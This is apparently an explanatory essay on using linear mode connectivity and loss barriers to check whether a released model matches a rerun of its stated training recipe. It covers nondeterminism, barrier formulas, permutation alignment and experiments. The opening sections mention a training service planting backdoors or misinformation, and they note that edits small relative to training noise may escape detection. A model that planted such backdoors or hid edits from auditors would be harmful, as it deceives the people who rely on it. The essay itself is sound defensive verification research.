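# Linear mode connectivity as a test of whether two training runs share a basin

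## Checking a released model by training it again

A neural network's parameters are a long list of numbers, so two networks with the same layout can be averaged number by number, in any proportion. If all of these averages perform about as well as the two original networks, the pair is linearly mode connected, and researchers say that both lie in one basin. Networks that start from different random numbers usually lack this property, but two copies of one network that are trained separately after an early stage of training often have it, even if the rest of the data comes in a different order.

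That regularity suggests a way to check where a model came from. Suppose a developer publishes a model along with its code and training data. A sceptical outsider could train the model again and test whether the new copy shares a basin with the published one. If retrained copies always shared a basin with honestly published models and never with tampered ones, blending the two models' weights would reveal tampering. Those two conditions need different kinds of evidence.

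### Weights, loss and the training loop

The numbers in the list are the network's weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the right answers. A language model has a low loss when it gives high probability to the tokens that really came next. Training is a search for weights with low loss.

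Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, set out the usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent. It starts from an initialization, a set of random weights that the software typically draws from a distribution centred on zero. At each step the software takes a small batch of training examples, computes the average loss on them and works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that loss fastest. Then it moves the weights a little the other way:

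new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. Large models are mostly trained with more elaborate versions of the rule, but the loop is the same. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so two runs that see the same examples in a different order end at different weights.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for 9,536 steps. Each step used 256 rows of 1,024 tokens, for about 2.5 billion tokens in total. A single number, the seed, determined both the random initialization and the data order.

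Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, which they divide into stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific set, such as model conversations or people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a release with checkpoints from six such stages, three of pretraining and its extensions and three of fine-tuning. Someone who repeats only the fine-tuning starts from the original pretrained weights, so the new run shares a long training history with the original, whereas repeating the pretraining means starting from random weights.

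### A release and a rerun

A developer publishes a model's weights (the released model), along with the code and data that it says produced them. A checker with no special access to the developer's machines wants to know whether that claim is true.

There are several reasons to doubt an account of how a model was trained. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of a start-up that pays a service to train a model on its own educational data. The service could add examples that spread misinformation, plant a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger), or stop training early to save money. The paper proposes having an auditor repeat the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes the same problem for a regulator: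 a "Prover" claims that certain data produced certain weights, and a "Verifier" has to decide whether to believe it. The Verifier could repeat the entire run, but Choi and colleagues think this would take far too much computing power for routine use, since a government that did it for every model would need as much as all the developers combined.

Most releases do not include enough information for anyone to train the model again. A survey of sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found none that came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. One exception is the Swiss model *Apertus 1.5*, whose report (2026) lists public code, datasets and intermediate checkpoints for every stage. Another is OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, which a European consortium published in December 2026 with weights, checkpoints,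 training logs, code and data. However, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026), the consortium was still preparing the data from the final phase for publication, so a full rerun would have to wait. It would also need a lot of computing power, because the original run used 1,024 GPUs (the parallel processors used for nearly all such training) and about ten trillion tokens.

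### Why the two sets of weights differ

A checker who can afford to retrain the model and follows the recipe exactly will almost certainly get weights that differ from the released ones. Some publishers warn of this. The report on *TabOmics* (2026), a small model for biological data tables, gives the complete recipe with the recorded seeds but states that rerunning it will not reproduce the released weights bit for bit. The mismatch has innocent causes. The developers had not configured their GPUs for exact repeatability, and for some stages they had left one source of randomness in the programming language unfixed, so the synthetic training tables would come out differently.

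Underneath most mismatches is rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed count of significant digits and drops the rest. With three digits to spend, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250. The order of a sum can then change its result, as a three-number example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

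0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The two sums are mathematically equal, but rounding makes their computed results differ. On the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, so it is lost before the subtraction. On the second line, the two huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

Training consists largely of long sums, and a GPU computes each one by splitting it among many small processors and combining the partial results. The way it splits the sum determines the order of addition, and depends on the chip, the software version and often the batch size. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng et al., 2026) identifies this order as the main factor that determines the exact bits of a result. Lesser factors include whether a chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

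Each discrepancy is tiny, but it changes the weights, which affect the next gradient, and this repeats over thousands of steps. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version and the seed, turned on the settings that force repeatable operations, and still got different training results on three types of GPU. Models that diverge this way can have similar overall accuracy but give very different predictions on individual inputs.

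Besides rounding, the order of the data can also differ between runs. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that ordinary data-loading software changes the order of the batches when the number of GPUs changes, so a checker with a smaller cluster may unintentionally feed the model a different sequence. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different makes of chip, so a careful checker would want the starting weights as a file rather than regenerate them from the seed. Training noise is whatever varies between runs that follow one recipe, including data order, random alterations to the training examples, and rounding.

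Exact repetition is possible under some conditions. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a single GPU and got the same bits every time. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a manual page for the widely used training library, describes settings that replace unrepeatable operations with slower repeatable ones, though these settings don't guarantee identical results across different hardware or library versions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people overstate the problem, and that careful control of seeds and parallel execution makes it ordinary engineering. Speck and Shepard's small-scale results support this view. Their GPT-2 runs on two different machines had identical weights up to the step at which they deliberately changed one row of text. Donaghy and colleagues, who work for a company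 that makes software for exact replay, trained a larger model so that anyone can replay its steps exactly, at roughly five times the usual cost.

A publisher can make it possible for others to reproduce the released weights exactly by planning for it and committing the resources in advance, but few do. Without that preparation, an exact match would still be excellent evidence that the stated recipe produced the released weights. A mismatch wouldn't help the checker decide whether the publisher is honest, because it is about equally likely either way.

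### The argument and its two premises

The checker needs a comparison that is unaffected by training noise but can still detect tampering. One candidate is whether the released and retrained models share a basin, since they can do so even if their weights are some distance apart. The checker tests this by measuring the loss barrier, which is roughly the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. If the barrier is near zero, the models are linearly mode connected.

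Two more terms make the proposal precise. An honest reproduction is a model that someone trains again from the stated code, data and starting weights, so that only training noise separates it from the original. An edit is any deliberate change that the publisher does not disclose, whether to the finished weights or to the training that produced them. (A poisoned dataset that the publisher openly lists is not an edit in this sense. The rerun would faithfully reproduce the poison.) The argument for the test then goes:

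1. If the publisher made no edit, an honest reproduction shares a basin with the released model.
2. If the publisher made an edit, an honest reproduction does not share a basin with the released model.

Together these would make the barrier a complete test, because a high barrier would mean the model was edited and a barrier near zero would mean the release was honest.

Each premise supports only one of those verdicts. Premise 1 lets the checker accuse, because if honest reruns always share the basin, a high barrier points to an edit. Without premise 2, though, a low barrier would not show that the model is unedited. Premise 2 lets the checker acquit when the barrier is low, but if it held alone, a high barrier would mean very little.

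Premise 1 also starts with more support than premise 2, because there are already experiments to draw on. Speck and Shepard credit Frankle and colleagues (2020) with establishing linear mode connectivity between runs that differ only in the noise of stochastic gradient descent, which is close to what a checker's rerun would be. Whether the result holds for every kind of run, including runs that share no earlier training, is an empirical question. Premise 2 is false if taken literally. A publisher who changes the last digit of a single weight has made an edit, but nobody would expect the loss to change noticeably. Its defenders would have to weaken it to something like "edits large enough to matter leave the basin", and then find out which edits those are.

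The test can flag an honest release as edited (a false alarm) or pass an edited release (a miss). The first error happens when premise 1 fails, and the second when premise 2 fails. Choi and colleagues' definition of a valid protocol limits both errors by requiring the Verifier to accept an honest Prover and reject a false account, each with high probability. Since no measured barrier is exactly zero, the checker has to choose a cut-off, and a stricter one catches more edits but also flags more honest releases.

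Because most publishers are presumably honest, even a test with a low false alarm rate can flag more honest releases than edited ones. For example, if ten of 1,000 releases were edited, a test that catches 80 percent of edited releases and flags 5 percent of honest ones would flag eight edited models and about fifty honest ones.

### What the checker does not have

Someone checking a released model has no unaltered copy to compare it with. A researcher studying edits can train a model, copy it, change the copy and compare the two. Speck and Shepard took a similar approach, pairing each altered run with an unaltered one. Because their training was exactly repeatable, any difference between the paired runs came from the alteration.

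Call the released weights R, the checker's rerun H, and the weights that the stated recipe would have given on the publisher's own machines O. If the release is honest, R and O are the same. If the publisher changed the finished weights, O may sit on a disk somewhere, but the checker will never see it. If the publisher tampered with the training itself, O may never have existed. The difference that the checker can compute is

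R − H = (R − O) + (O − H)

The first bracket is the effect of the edit and the second is training noise. The checker can observe only their sum. More reruns, each of which takes a full training run, can help the checker estimate the typical size of training noise, but no number of them recovers the particular O − H in this comparison. An edit that is easy to detect by comparing the release with an exact twin may therefore be undetectable by comparing it with a rerun, if the edit's effect is small relative to the noise.

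## What a loss barrier measures

For any mixing fraction α between 0 and 1, the checker can blend the released weights R with the rerun's weights H:

W(α) = (1 − α)R + αH

At α = 0 the blend is the released model, at α = 1 it is the rerun, and at α = 0.5 it is the midpoint between them. A weight that is 0.8 in R and 0.4 in H becomes 0.7 in the blend at α = 0.25. Nobody trains the blends. The checker runs each one on the same data and records its loss, L(α), usually at between ten and fifty evenly spaced fractions. The result is a curve that starts at the released model's loss and ends at the rerun's. The loss barrier is the curve's largest rise above a baseline:

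barrier = max over α of [ L(α) − ((1 − α)L(0) + αL(1)) ]

The subtracted term is the height, at α, of the chord, which is the straight line between the two endpoint losses. If the loss surface between the two models is bowl-shaped, the curve lies below the chord and the barrier is zero. The barrier can't be negative, because the curve and the chord meet at both ends.

### Two baselines

This version of the formula comes from Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. An earlier one, from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, takes the highest point on the curve and subtracts the plain average of the two endpoints:

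barrier = max over α of L(α) − ½(L(0) + L(1))

The formulas agree when the two models have equal losses. Suppose the released model has a loss of 2.0, the rerun has a loss of 3.0, and the loss rises at a constant rate along the line between them. There is no hump, so the chord formula gives zero, but the mean formula gives 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5. The mean formula never gives less than half the difference between the endpoint losses, because the maximum loss on the line is at least the higher endpoint loss.

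The mean formula can also come out too low. With the same endpoints, the loss might jump to 2.9 a tenth of the way along, where the chord is at 2.1, and then stay below 3.0 until the rerun. The rise above the chord is 0.8, but the mean formula still gives 0.5 because the highest loss on the curve is still the rerun's 3.0.

*AlphaWiSE* (2026), a study of weight blending in models that learn from several kinds of data in stages, reports the loss at eleven points between one pair of checkpoints. The loss started at 0.69 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms), rose to 3.66 at the midpoint, peaked at 4.99 at α = 0.7 and fell to 1.09 at the other end. The losses at the two endpoints are close, so the choice of baseline matters little.

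| Path | Above the mean | Above the chord | Midpoint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb from 2.0 to 3.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Same ends, early jump to 2.9, 2.5 at the midpoint | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 |
| *AlphaWiSE* pair | 4.10 | 4.02 | 2.77 |

The chord suits the checker better. A difference between the endpoint losses may be interesting, since an edit could have made the released model worse, but the checker can measure that directly, without blending the models. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) also uses the chord so that a plain difference between the endpoints doesn't count as a barrier. Both formulas are still in use, and their results can differ by at most half the gap between the endpoint losses, so barriers from different papers are comparable only if those losses were nearly equal.

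### Error, data, grid and cut-off

Frankle and colleagues measured error, the share of images that a network classifies wrongly, while most later work measures loss. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a network might get eight of ten images right with 99 percent confidence and give the correct answer a probability of only 0.1 percent on the other two. Its average loss would be about 1.39, nearly all of it from the two confident mistakes. A blend might get only six images right, with 60 percent confidence, and give the correct answer a probability of 30 percent on the other four. Its average loss would be lower, about 0.79, even though its error would be 40 percent instead of 20 percent.

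In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained pairs of small networks from the same starting weights on separate halves of an image collection. For one type of network, the barrier was zero, but the blends were about 16 percentage points less accurate than the networks they came from. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples so closely that it becomes overconfident on new ones. Blending reduces the overconfidence, which lowers the loss, but it doesn't restore the lost accuracy.

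The same study shows that whether a barrier appears can depend on the data used to measure the loss. Two networks with different starting weights had a clear barrier on their training images, where the blends' accuracy fell by about 80 percent. On test images, the loss curve was flat over the same stretch, so someone who checked only the test loss might have concluded that the two networks shared a basin. Frankle and colleagues also found somewhat higher barriers on training data than on test data for their two largest image networks, though not for the smaller ones.

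For language models, researchers usually measure the barrier on text that the developers kept out of training. Speck and Shepard used 512 such passages of 1,024 tokens each, so that memorized text could not affect the result. A model that sees most of its training text only once has less opportunity to overfit, so I expect its barriers on training and held-out text to differ less. The checker has the training data and can measure both.

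A coarse grid can miss a hump between two grid points, so on fixed data it can only understate the barrier. Frankle and colleagues used 30 fractions, Speck and Shepard used 21 and the grokking study used 51. Entezari and colleagues found that the loss at the midpoint was within 0.0001 of the maximum for their networks, so they reported only the midpoint, and *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) builds the midpoint into its definition. Using only the midpoint is reasonable when two networks come from the same recipe and nothing favours one end of the line, but an edited release and an honest rerun don't meet those conditions. In the *AlphaWiSE* example, the peak is at α = 0.7, and a midpoint check would have missed almost a third of the barrier.

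Finally, the test needs a cut-off above which two runs no longer count as connected. Frankle and colleagues allowed error to rise by up to 2 percent, but that figure has no equivalent in nats, and a rise of 0.1 nats may be trivial for one model and serious for another. One remedy is to divide the barrier by one known to be large, as Speck and Shepard do with the barrier between models trained from different seeds.

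### Dips, humps and basins

A loss curve can have a large hump and still have no barrier. For example, if five evenly spaced losses are 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0, the chord is level at 1.0 and no point is above it, so the barrier is zero. But the curve dips to 0.6 twice, with a rise of 0.3 between the dips, which would be unexpected inside a single bowl.

Hepburn and colleagues ran into curves like this and measured the hump from the bottoms of the hollows. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, devised a more general measure, the convexity gap, to sort fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT into groups. It is the largest barrier on any part of the line:

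convexity gap = max over β and γ of barrier(W(β), W(γ))

In the five-point example, the stretch between the second and fourth points has the largest barrier, 0.3, so the convexity gap is 0.3. The whole line is one of the candidate stretches, so the gap is never smaller than the barrier of the whole line. Computing the gap requires no extra model runs because it uses the losses already measured on the grid. But because the gap is the largest of many differences, noise in the curve raises it more than it raises the barrier.

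Juneja and colleagues use the same idea to define a basin. For a tolerance ε, an ε-convex basin is a convex region of weight space (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) in which every weighted average of points satisfies

L(α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ) ≤ ε + α₁L(w₁) + … + αₙL(wₙ)

where the mixing fractions are not negative and add up to 1. With two points, the condition limits how far the loss can rise above the chord. It follows quickly that no two models in such a basin have a convexity gap above ε. Any stretch of the line between them also lies in the region, so the two-point condition applies to the ends of that stretch and caps its barrier at ε.

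However, a set of models can be connected in pairs without forming a basin of this kind. Suppose a blend of three models, with shares a, b and c, has a loss of 27abc. A blend of only two models has a zero share of the third, so its loss is zero, and every pair is perfectly connected. The equal blend of all three has a loss of 27 × ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1. Juneja and colleagues found a milder version of this in BERT. When they mapped the loss on flat planes through three models from one well-connected group, it still rose slightly in the middle.

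Two models can each be linearly connected to a third without being linearly connected to each other. For example, a network with two weights, x and y, and a loss of (x² + y² − 1)² has zero loss everywhere on a circle of radius 1. If three models lie on the circle at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, neighbours have a barrier of 1/16, because the straight line between them passes only slightly inside the circle. The first and third have a barrier of 9/16. If a barrier below 0.1 counts as sharing a basin, the middle model shares a basin with each of the others, but they don't share one with each other.

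Researchers in this field usually use "basin" in the looser, pairwise sense, which is all a checker can test with one release and one rerun. A checker with several reruns should compare every pair, because two reruns that each connect to the release may not connect to each other.

### Why the path has to be straight

Two models at opposite ends of the circle have a barrier of 1 along the straight line through its centre, but the path around the circle has zero loss. Since 2018, researchers have similarly found curved paths of low loss between real networks that were trained separately. This property is called mode connectivity, without the "linear".

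Researchers find curved low-loss paths between networks by training the paths. For image classifiers, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, used a method that starts with a few points on the straight line between two networks. An algorithm then moves the points towards lower loss while keeping them in a chain, as if springs joined them, and adds more points wherever the loss between two neighbours is still high. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that a path with just one adjustable bend greatly reduced the barrier between small language models of the GPT-2 type. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, found curved paths between image generators, and between models that match pictures with captions, by moving one network towards the other a few layers at a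 time and retraining it after each move.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* also proves that there are exceptions in narrow enough networks, where the solutions with zero loss can fall into separate pieces that no path connects without a rise in loss. In networks of ordinary size, however, a curved path of low loss seems to connect almost any two solutions. Such a path is useless to the checker, because an edited model that still performs well would presumably be connected to the honest rerun too. Juneja and colleagues found curves of nearly constant loss even between BERT models that had learned different strategies and had a clear barrier on the straight line between them.

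A failed search for a low-loss path would be no more informative, because the outcome depends on how well someone searched. When Yao and colleagues replaced one training rule with a simpler one and changed nothing else, their method could no longer keep the loss low. Measuring the barrier along a straight line requires no search, so two people with the same weights, data and grid will get the same result, apart from rounding.

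### Identical models with a barrier between them

The straight line has a weakness of its own, which a network with two weights is enough to show. Let

f(x) = relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x)

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each of the two terms is a hidden unit, a small component that multiplies its input by a weight and applies a simple function. Model A has weights (1, −1). For a positive x its first unit outputs x and its second outputs 0, and for a negative x the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. Either way the sum is |x|, the size of x without its sign.

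Model B has weights (−1, 1). Its units are model A's in reverse order, so it computes the same function, |x|.

Now blend them. The weights at mixing fraction α are (1 − 2α, 2α − 1), and the blend computes |1 − 2α| × |x|. At the midpoint both weights are 0 and so is every output. If the task is to predict |x| and the test inputs are 1 and −1, the right answer is 1 both times, and the squared error is

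L(α) = (1 − |1 − 2α|)²

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 1 or −1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |

The barrier is 1, as bad as a model that always outputs zero, between two models that a user could not tell apart. So a high barrier does not prove that two models behave differently, because they may store the same function with their weights in a different order.

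Swapping B's two units changes its weights to (1, −1), the same as A's, and the barrier disappears. Reordering one network's interchangeable units to match another's before comparing weights is called permutation alignment. In a larger network, reordering the units of one layer also requires reordering the connections into the next layer, so that each unit's output still goes where it went before. Finding the matching order is easy with two units, but a layer of ten has 3,628,800 possible orders, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of units.

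Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this explains most barriers between separately trained networks. They proposed that nearly all the solutions ordinary training finds would lie in one basin if the networks' units were reordered correctly. They could not search all the orders, so they trained more than 3,000 networks and compared the barriers between them with the barriers between shuffled copies of a single network. The two sets of barriers were similar, as expected if separately trained networks are roughly shuffled copies of each other. Entezari and colleagues also proved a limited version of the conjecture, for very wide networks with one hidden layer and random weights.

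*Git Re-Basin* (2022) then provided three algorithms that find a good order of neurons in seconds to minutes, and removed the barrier between large image networks. The barrier remained between thin networks. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out that the success depended on networks 16 to 32 times wider than normal and on a particular kind of normalization layer. For a simple two-layer network, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* finds that the barrier left after alignment falls, rises and falls again as the network gets wider, a pattern called "double descent".

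According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the existing evidence showed only that each pair of networks can be connected by reordering neurons, not that a single order for each network would connect it to all the others at once.

An honest reproduction that starts from the publisher's own initial weights should rarely need alignment, because unit 17 in one copy begins as unit 17 in the other. Juneja and colleagues ran one of the *Git Re-Basin* methods on their BERT models, which shared pretrained weights, and the best order it found was the one the models already had. The barriers between those models therefore probably did not come from shuffled units. Alignment becomes necessary if the checker has to start from different random weights, or if the publisher reordered units when converting the file to another format.

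### Aligning large language models

Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, have more ways to store one function than reordering units. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list several of them. A transformer's attention layers, which move information between tokens, consist of parallel parts called heads, and the order of the heads makes no difference. Inside a head, one matrix turns each token into a "query" and another turns it into a "key", and only the products of queries and keys affect the output. Multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix M and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of M, and the two changes cancel:

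(QM)(KM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QMM⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

Some designs encode token positions in a way that restricts which M will work. The network's main internal vector, which every layer reads and adds to, can also be rotated without changing the output, as long as all the layers' weights are rotated to match. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks (the experts), have further symmetries because the order of the experts is arbitrary. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that alignment cut the barrier between small image models with four experts from about 0.37 to 0.04.

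Li and Shen first match the two models' weights as closely as these symmetries allow. For language models, this barely changes the barrier. Between two versions of Pythia-1B, an openly published model with a billion weights, it went from 4.60 nats to 4.75. Nearly all of the reduction comes from their second step. They pick a random mixing fraction, blend the two models, measure the blend's loss on some text, and adjust the rotations and other continuous transformations of both models to lower that loss. They repeat this tens of thousands of times. These adjustments change what the blends compute without changing what either model computes.

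| Pair of models | Barrier before (nats) | Barrier after (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| 1.8B models trained on different datasets | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

These barriers use the mean formula, but the endpoint losses are close enough that the chord would give similar numbers. The convexity gap can be much larger. Li and Shen report perplexities, whose logarithms are losses. For Pythia-6.9B after alignment, the perplexity is about 13 at both ends, falls below 10 a tenth of the way in from either side, and reaches 15.7 in the middle. The loss at the middle is 0.18 nats above the ends but about 0.48 above the two low points. The low points may exist because Li and Shen tuned the alignment on text from the same collection that they tested it on, since the path before alignment has no such low points.

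The blends also performed much worse than the original model, even when the barrier was low. Pythia-1B answers about 84 percent of one set of science questions correctly, while the aligned blend answered 64 percent and the unaligned blend 36 percent.

For a checker, this kind of alignment has the same problem as a curved path. It searches for transformations that lower the loss on the line, so a low barrier afterwards partly reflects the search. It lowered the barrier to 0.55 nats even for two models trained on data from different collections, a far larger difference than most edits would make. It is safer to use matching that only reorders units and doesn't use the loss, and safer still to use the starting weights if they are available.

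### Curvature and small gains along the line

Two models can pass the barrier test even when the loss around the line between them changes in ways that the loss on the line does not show. Di Carlo and colleagues looked at curvature, meaning how steeply the loss climbs to either side of the path. Curvature can increase along a path while the loss on it stays constant, just as a valley can narrow while its floor stays level.

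Di Carlo and colleagues first measured the curvature of the loss along curved paths between separately trained image networks. The loss stayed low, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. This affects training because each step is noisy. In a simplified model, let y be the position along the valley, x the position across it, and the loss ½g(y)x², so that g(y) is the steepness of the walls. The floor, at x = 0, is level. Noise of strength T keeps pushing the network off the floor, and the same displacement raises the loss more where the walls are steeper. Averaged over time, the network moves as if the floor had a height of T × ln g(y), so it drifts towards the wider parts of the valley. Di Carlo and colleagues call the resulting obstacle an entropic barrier. When they placed networks partway along a real path and trained them with their movement restricted to it, the networks drifted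 back to the ends, faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates.

They then repeated the experiment along straight lines between copies that shared their early training and then saw the data in different orders. The later the branch point (the training step at which the copies part), the lower the loss barrier, but a bump in curvature still appeared at some branch points too late to produce a loss barrier. The checker could therefore measure curvature as a second, more sensitive signal. *SAM-on-the-Curve* measures it directly by finding, at each blend, the largest increase in loss that any small change of a fixed size to the weights can cause. But these copies differed only in data order, as honest reruns might, so a bump in curvature is evidence of an edit only if it is clearly larger than the bumps between honest reruns.

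The curve can also show small improvements. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 wide image networks, then aligned and blended them in pairs. A tenth of the way from either end, the blends were on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate on test images than the nearer original. Blends of unaligned pairs were 0.07 points less accurate at the same place, and moving the same distance in a random direction made almost no difference. The gain therefore seems to require another trained network with its units in matching order. These networks all had different random starts, so it is an open question whether a release and its rerun would show the same gain. The barrier measures only the worst point on the line and would not show such a gain, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve as well.

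## When two training runs settle into the same basin

For networks that start from random weights, the first premise holds only if the two runs share enough early training. Before 2020 there was little evidence either way. Frankle and colleagues knew of one earlier case of a straight low-loss path between separately trained networks. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter had trained small networks from the same starting weights on separate subsets of a handwritten-digit dataset, and the test error stayed constant along the line between them. Frankle and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks behave the same way at the start of training and, if not, whether they do later.

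### Copying a network partway through training

Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Copy it, and train both copies to the end, each with its own random data order and its own random alterations to the images.
3. Blend the two finished networks and measure the barrier.

The copies branch at step k, and repeating the procedure for many values of k shows how early they can branch and still end up in the same basin. Frankle and colleagues' cut-off of 2 percentage points allows for measurement noise and matches the small rises that other researchers had found on curved low-loss paths. Each result averages nine comparisons, three for each of three sets of starting weights.

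With k = 0, the copies share only their starting weights. LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, passed the test, with error rising by less than one percentage point. Every other network failed badly. ResNet-20, which sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, gets about 8 percent of them wrong. The worst blends of its two copies did no better than random guessing, which is wrong 90 percent of the time.

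All of these networks became stable later, and most of them early in training:

| Network | Images | Copies stay connected from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | The start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training (step 1,000) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% (step 2,000) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, a much larger photo collection | 16% (epoch 28) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% (epoch 18) |

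(An epoch is one pass through the training images.) LeNet has about 266,000 weights and ResNet-20 has about 274,000, so the number of weights doesn't explain why LeNet is the exception. LeNet also had an easier task, fewer layers, and a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Any of these differences might explain the result, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

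The percentages in the table measure error on test images. The two ImageNet networks have somewhat higher barriers on training images, so by that measure ResNet-50's copies become connected later, and Inception-v3's don't become connected at any branch point that Frankle and colleagues tried. A checker who used training data could therefore flag an honest pair that would pass on test data.

Late branch points might look better simply because the copies have fewer steps left in which to drift apart, and copies made after the last step are identical. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but trained every copy for the full number of steps, whatever its branch point, and restarted the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. The results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. So, at least for these two networks, the outcome depends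 on the state of the network when the copies split, not on how many steps remain.

Di Carlo and colleagues found a similarly quick decline in the loss barrier, both for ResNet-20 and for a 110-layer network that sorts images into 100 classes.

### A change of one bit

The copies in these experiments were trained on different data in different orders. A careful checker can avoid these differences by using the publisher's own starting weights, data order and image augmentations, so that only rounding differs. One might expect such a small difference to do less damage.

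Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that a tiny change to one initial weight affects training about as much as varying the usual sources of randomness, at least as measured by the networks' outputs. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 with every source of randomness fixed, then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies were 25.74 and 25.56 percent after one epoch, and 41.27 and 30.85 percent after three. By the end of training, both were close to 90 percent accurate, but the networks themselves were different.

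To compare this with other kinds of training noise, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each kind. Pairs that differed by only one bit disagreed on 10.6 percent of the test images on average, compared with 10.7 percent for pairs that differed in everything (starting weights, data order, image alterations and rounding). Pairs that differed only because the GPU library ran its faster, unrepeatable operations disagreed on 10.5 percent. The pattern was the same for a small language model and for a larger network on ImageNet. The effect was again smaller on the digit task, with 0.30 percent disagreement after a one-bit change and 0.56 percent for all sources together.

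The loss surface of a linear model, which has no hidden layers, is a single bowl, so every run ends at nearly the same place. A one-bit change altered none of the model's test predictions. Adding one hidden layer made the variation in loss more than 10,000 times larger.

These measurements compare outputs, but a checker needs to know about barriers, and one of the results suggests that two networks' outputs can differ even without a barrier between them. Summers and Dinneen kept training exactly repeatable for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the runs differ. The final networks varied nearly as much as if the runs had differed from the start. Epoch 50 is 10 percent of the way through training, well past the point at which Frankle and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had become stable. The two studies used different networks, but it seems likely that many of Summers and Dinneen's pairs shared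 a basin and still disagreed on plenty of images.

### One nudge, then identical training

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured the barriers that a single small change produces. Frankle and colleagues had let the noise continue from the branch point to the end of training, so a large barrier could come from a network that was sensitive to noise or from a lot of noise. To separate these causes, Kwok and colleagues trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, nudged the weights of one copy, and then trained both copies with the same data order, the same image alterations and exactly repeatable arithmetic. The two copies ended with identical weights when neither was nudged, so the nudge caused any barrier between them.

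They expressed the size of a nudge as a share of the network's overall scale at initialization. They nudged the network either along the gradient on a random batch of training images, which imitates a stray training step, or in a random direction. In the main experiments, they trained a version of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and measured the barrier above the chord on training data.

At the start of training, a nudge of 0.01 percent produced a large barrier. Kwok and colleagues then nudged fewer and fewer weights, and changing a single weight was still enough. That change is much smaller than the differences GPU arithmetic causes by itself. Nudges in both kinds of direction produced high barriers at this stage, as did nudges to the normalization layers alone, so the fragility seems to belong to the whole untrained network rather than to one sensitive part.

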